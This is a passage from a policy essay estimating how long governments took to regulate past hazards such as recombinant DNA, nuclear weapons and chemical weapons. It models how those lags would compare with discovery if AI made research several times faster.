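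Critics also point out that old law often covers new technology. Chesterman accepts that existing law has some gaps when applied to AI. For example, maritime law long defined a ship as "manned", and many countries forbid drivers to leave a car unattended. Legislators can amend such rules without rebuilding the legal system, and courts can apply existing law on product safety and human rights to AI. Britain's 1974 workplace safety act and Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention were adapted to genetic engineering in much the same way.

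Gary Marchant's point about crowded legislative sessions is a partial answer, since even willing legislators have a queue. Delay on a particular technology may be a choice about priorities, but faster invention would still lengthen the queue. He could also reply that a law may cover a new technology but fit it badly, as the American ban on cancer-causing food additives did for decades. Chesterman gives another example, a 1984 American computer crime law under which, read literally, people could be jailed for sharing a password with their spouse.

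Pierce's history of steamboats also gives Marchant some support. In 1852 Congress set up a board to prevent boiler explosions. The board had to follow few procedures and faced no review by federal courts, and within five years it had taken the steps needed to reduce explosions. Lighter procedure probably helped, but the explosions were also frequent and obvious, so officials had little reason to doubt the danger.

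The critics better explain why the first rules for the six technologies compared here came late. Officials had years to add a screening condition to research grants, and governments had decades to ban chemical weapons. Marchant's case is stronger once a rule exists and someone has to keep revising it.

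## What would these lags mean if discovery sped up several-fold?

Suppose discovery ran five times as fast as it did in the historical cases, and governments took just as long to write rules. A rule with a 15-year lag would then arrive after 75 "old-pace years" of discovery, meaning as much discovery as 75 calendar years used to bring. In general, a lag of L years would equal k × L old-pace years, where k is the speed-up factor. The table gives the results in old-pace years.

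| Lag, if it stays fixed | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 years (Berg's letter to the NIH guidelines) | 5.7 | 9.5 | 19 |
| 15 years (about the wait for a ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research) | 45 | 75 | 150 |
| 24.6 years (Trinity to the NPT) | 73.8 | 123 | 246 |
| 82 years (Ypres to the Chemical Weapons Convention) | 246 | 410 | 820 |

At k = 5, even the NIH's 1.9-year lag would contain almost a decade of discovery at the old pace. The largest figures are less believable because they require the faster pace to last for the whole lag, and the main forecast of a tenfold speed-up, discussed below, covers only ten years. If discovery then returned to its old pace, the lag before the NPT would contain about 115 years of discovery at that pace instead of 246, and the lag before the Chemical Weapons Convention 172 instead of 820.

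### Which part of a lag would shrink?

Faster discovery might shorten the waiting time, because worrying experiments would come sooner. It would not by itself shorten the response time, when officials draft, negotiate and ratify. A better formula is therefore:

lag = waiting time ÷ k + response time

With ten years' waiting, five years' response and k = 5, the lag falls from 15 years to 7. That looks like an improvement, but seven years at five times the old pace hold 35 old-pace years, more than twice the original 15. Multiplying the formula by k shows why:

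old-pace years before the rule = waiting time + k × response time

If discovery sped up k-fold, the waiting would still span ten years' worth of discovery at the old pace, but each calendar year officials took to respond would span k years' worth. At a fivefold speedup, they would have to respond in one year instead of five to keep the total at 15.

This assumes that triggers speed up as much as discovery does. An alarming paper or a rival's weapons test would probably come sooner, but a change of government would not. If no trigger came sooner, the lag would stay at 15 years and the total would be 75, so the likely range in this example is 35 to 75.

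The next table applies the formula to six real rules at k = 5.

| Rule | Start of the response | Waiting + response, in years | Lag at k = 5 | Old-pace years before the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US block on embryo trials | House committee includes the clause, June 2015 | 3.0 + 0.5 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA | Berg's letter, July 1974 | 1.8 + 1.9 | 2.3 | 11.3 |
| US pause on gain-of-function funding | NSABB asks journals to omit details, December 2011 | 0.3 + 2.8 | 2.9 | 14.3 |
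| NPT | UN adopts the Irish resolution, December 1961 | 16.4 + 8.2 | 11.5 | 57.4 |
| US framework on DNA synthesis | Officials take up the NSABB's report, June 2007 | 4.9 + 17.9 | 18.9 | 94.4 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Geneva conference puts the subject on its agenda, August 1968 | 53.3 + 28.7 | 39.4 | 196.8 |

The block on embryo trials does best because Congress took only six months after a committee wrote the clause. The gain-of-function pause had a shorter lag than the NIH guidelines but does worse at k = 5, because federal advisers got involved almost immediately and the government then took nearly three years to act.

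These results depend heavily on when the response began. For DNA synthesis, one could argue that officials only took the matter seriously in October 2023, when President Biden signed his order on AI. The wait would then be 21.3 years and the response 1.5 years, and the total would fall from 94 old-pace years to 29. The order was partly a reaction to new technology, so faster discovery might well have brought it forward.

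### Where the comparison breaks down

These calculations fit chemical weapons poorly. No discovery in chemistry prompted governments to put gas on the Geneva agenda in 1968, so faster discovery might not have shortened the 53-year wait at all. Armies also had deadly gases by 1918, and later discoveries such as nerve agents worsened an existing danger.

Faster physics would have led to the idea of a nuclear bomb sooner, but a government would still have had to build plants to make plutonium or enriched uranium. Unless construction had also sped up, the number of countries with the bomb would have grown less than k times as fast.

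For part of the 1.9-year lag for recombinant DNA, scientists voluntarily stopped the experiments that worried them most. If discovery had been faster, the rest of biology would have sped up, but not the work that Berg's committee had asked them to defer. A voluntary pause becomes more valuable as k rises, because each month of it holds back more research.

CRISPR is a different case because the Oviedo Convention was already in force when it appeared. Governments opened that treaty for signature about 15 years before the CRISPR paper and took 2.7 years to bring it into force. If discovery had sped up fivefold on the day the treaty opened for signature, CRISPR would have arrived only a few months after the treaty took effect. With a sixfold speedup, it would have arrived before the treaty took effect.

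The same calculation applies to mirror life. In December 2024 scientists thought a mirror organism was at least a decade away, and the American funding ban followed 1.6 years later. If discovery had been five times faster (k = 5), a decade's work would have taken two years and the ban would still have been in time. At k = 10 the work would have taken one year, and the ban could have been seven months late.

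### How many hazards would lack rules at once?

Faster discovery may also produce dangerous technologies more often. Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, gives the average number of hazards without a binding rule as the rate at which new ones arrive multiplied by the average time each waits for a rule.

| | New hazards per year | Average lag in years | Average number without a rule |
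|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 0.1 | 15 | 1.5 |
| k = 5, whole lag unchanged | 0.5 | 15 | 7.5 |
| k = 5, waiting time shortened | 0.5 | 7 | 3.5 |

If hazards arrive at random and do not affect one another's lags, every hazard would have a rule about 22 per cent of the time at the old pace. With the shortened lag at k = 5, that would fall to 3 per cent, and officials would usually have several unregulated hazards to deal with at once.

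The rate of one new hazard a decade is an assumption. The six technologies compared here were first demonstrated within a span of 97 years, but they were not chosen as a complete list. Little's law also describes a long-run average, so it works only if hazards eventually get rules, since a hazard that never gets them stays in the count forever.

The calculation is probably too optimistic about k = 5, because it assumes governments can work on any number of rules at once. If a legislature can finish only one such rule every four years, it can easily handle one new hazard a decade. At k = 5, a new hazard arrives every two years, so the backlog grows by 2.5 hazards per decade and never levels off. In this example, the legislature falls behind permanently once k exceeds 2.5.

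Faster discovery should also produce more defences. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions better protective equipment and ultraviolet light that kills germs in indoor air. An unregulated hazard would then be less dangerous than it used to be, provided somebody builds and installs the defences in time.

### The argument for a century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI is likely to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, or k above 10. They start from the growth in AI's capacity for research. In early 2025 they estimated that the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold each year, while the computing power available to run models was growing 2.5-fold. Together these allow AI to do 25 times as much work each year as the year before, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent. Once AI does as much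 research as people do, the total should therefore rise sharply.

Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because researchers find the easy ideas first and those working on the same subject at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. Using estimates of both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that reaching ten times the normal pace would take about 21.5 times today's research effort. Sustaining that pace as ideas get harder to find would require effort to grow by a further 40 per cent each year. Including the initial increase, effort would rise roughly 600-fold over ten years. In their cautious scenario, it grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI catches up with human researchers, far more than would be needed.

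The margin depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required increase to 10,000-fold, still well within their cautious scenario. But in a footnote they try a model in which researchers run out of work they can do in parallel and have to wait for results. In that model, the ten-million-fold increase makes progress only about 13 times faster, before counting the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and they concede "the case no longer seems clear". Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises a similar concern. Historically, a shortage of researchers and equipment has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of dividing up the work, but that could change if AI made research effort abundant.

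Their argument about institutions is that speeding up technology while people stay the same is like slowing people down. A tenfold speed-up would be like everyone being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. On that scale, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

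In 2022, before most of the recent progress in AI, Clarke and Whittlestone warned that faster science would make it even harder for governance to keep pace, and that weak governance would magnify the harm from dangerous technologies. The historical record gives this some support, since states have not become quicker at ratifying weapons treaties. It is stronger evidence that k would multiply the response time than it is for any particular value of k.

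### Would experiments and adoption hold hazards back?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades even if its abilities improve quickly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy a technology, not when someone develops it. Each stage between a new capability and its effects has its own speed limit: a company first has to turn the capability into a useful product, people then have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws often have to change as well.

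*AI as Normal Technology* reports that about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The paper compares AI with electricity, which factories could get the full benefit of only after they had reorganised.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the k that matters to a regulator is the speed-up in use, which may be much closer to 1 than the speed-up in discovery. Officials would also have many chances to step in before a new capability did serious harm. CFCs fit this well, since the damage came from their mass use and not from their discovery.

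The argument is weaker for a technology that can cause harm without anyone adopting it. The ferret experiments on bird flu took place in two laboratories, and an escape from either could have started an outbreak. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that companies can now release a new AI capability to users immediately, which removes a delay that used to give people time to adjust.

Their answer to catastrophic risks is resilience, meaning defences and institutions that can cope with harm nobody predicted. Narayanan opposes non-proliferation for AI because he thinks keeping a technology in few hands makes the shock more sudden when it does spread. The nuclear record gives little support for extending that view to weapons, since only ten countries have acquired nuclear weapons in 80 years, and no sudden shock has followed.

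Physical work would still slow down some dangerous biology. An experiment on infected ferrets takes as long as the infection does, however many AI systems analyse the results. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect mathematics and computational biology to speed up much more than drug development. So k might be 10 for designing a dangerous sequence and not much above 1 for testing it in animals. Someone who wanted to misuse the design would also need equipment and DNA, so the point where suppliers take orders is a useful place to enforce a rule.

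Narayanan and Kapoor probably have the stronger argument for most commercial products. A hazard that a single laboratory can create is much more worrying, because slow adoption does not protect anyone from it. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself repeatedly, though they doubt this would remove the outside obstacles.

### Could AI speed up rule-making too?

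AI might also shorten the response time. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI advisers that would predict a policy's effects and help design regulations, and AI brokers that would find agreements human negotiators had missed. They also suggest that AI could help verify treaties without exposing private information. A monitoring system that reported only violations would ease the problem Coe and Vaynman identified, in which inspectors learn too much about a rival's defences. But both governments would have to trust the software, which may well be difficult for a government that already distrusts foreign inspectors.

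If AI halved the five-year response in the earlier example, the lag at k = 5 would be 4.5 years. That lag would contain 22.5 years of discovery at the old pace, 50% more than the original 15. To keep the total at 15, officials would have to speed up as much as the researchers did.

Drafting was also rarely the slowest step. Faster drafting would not have changed officials' early preference for voluntary guidance on DNA synthesis. The Chemical Weapons Convention took 4.3 years to enter into force after governments had signed it. If discovery were five times faster (k = 5), that period would contain as much discovery as 21.5 years at the old pace, even if AI had written the whole treaty overnight.

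MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that superintelligent AI would dramatically shorten treaty talks. Some dangers may also arrive before AI is good enough to help with them. They therefore want governments to prepare early, for instance by letting officials use the best models for sensitive work. They also suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger that would mark the start of the acceleration, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. This could shorten the wait, but only if officials had also agreed what to do when the trigger came.

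Governments could instead try to lower k by slowing research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in advanced AI development between two rival countries. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed work would need less and less time to catch up with the leader. In the paper's example, the weaker country would need 12 months at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later.

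With less time to react, each side needs more monitoring to deter cheating. Eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of them. In the example, this happens after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. Gan presents these numbers as illustrative, and they depend on assumptions about what each government stands to gain or lose. But unlike k × L, the model shows that officials who take a fixed time to respond can be quick enough when a rule begins and too slow a year or two later.

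### Has AI multiplied the pace of research yet?

AI has taken over a growing share of some research tasks, but that is not a measured rise in k. MacAskill and Moorhouse relied partly on a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that the length of task the best systems could complete was doubling about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Two months later METR corrected its results for recent models downwards by up to 20 per cent. Even so, AI has improved faster on this measure than MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed, though the measure does not show how quickly scientists make discoveries.

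The most direct evidence comes from AI research. *When AI builds itself* (2026), by the American AI company Anthropic, describes how the company's staff first used chatbots to write short pieces of code and later used agents that could write and edit whole files. Anthropic says its model, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software in May 2026. This figure is self-reported and measures only who writes the code.

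AI can do a large share of the coding while k rises only a little. Suppose coding takes 40 per cent of the time on a research project, and AI makes it five times as fast. The project then takes 0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 5 = 68 per cent as long, so k is about 1.5. Even if coding took no time, k would reach only 1.7. Anthropic's figure is therefore compatible with less than a doubling in the pace of its research, and it is very little evidence about the pace of laboratory biology or chemistry.

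Any speed-up may not last, either. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI systems helping to build better AI systems, including cases where this only multiplies the speed of progress or soon fizzles out. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* expects friction to grow as developers add computing power and agents, with more of the work lost or repeated. It cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

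A short burst would have a much smaller effect than the first table implies. If discovery ran at k = 5 for three years and then returned to normal, a 15-year lag would contain 27 years' worth of discovery at the old pace instead of 75. That is still nearly twice the usual 15, and a government that takes five years to respond could not finish a rule before the burst ended.
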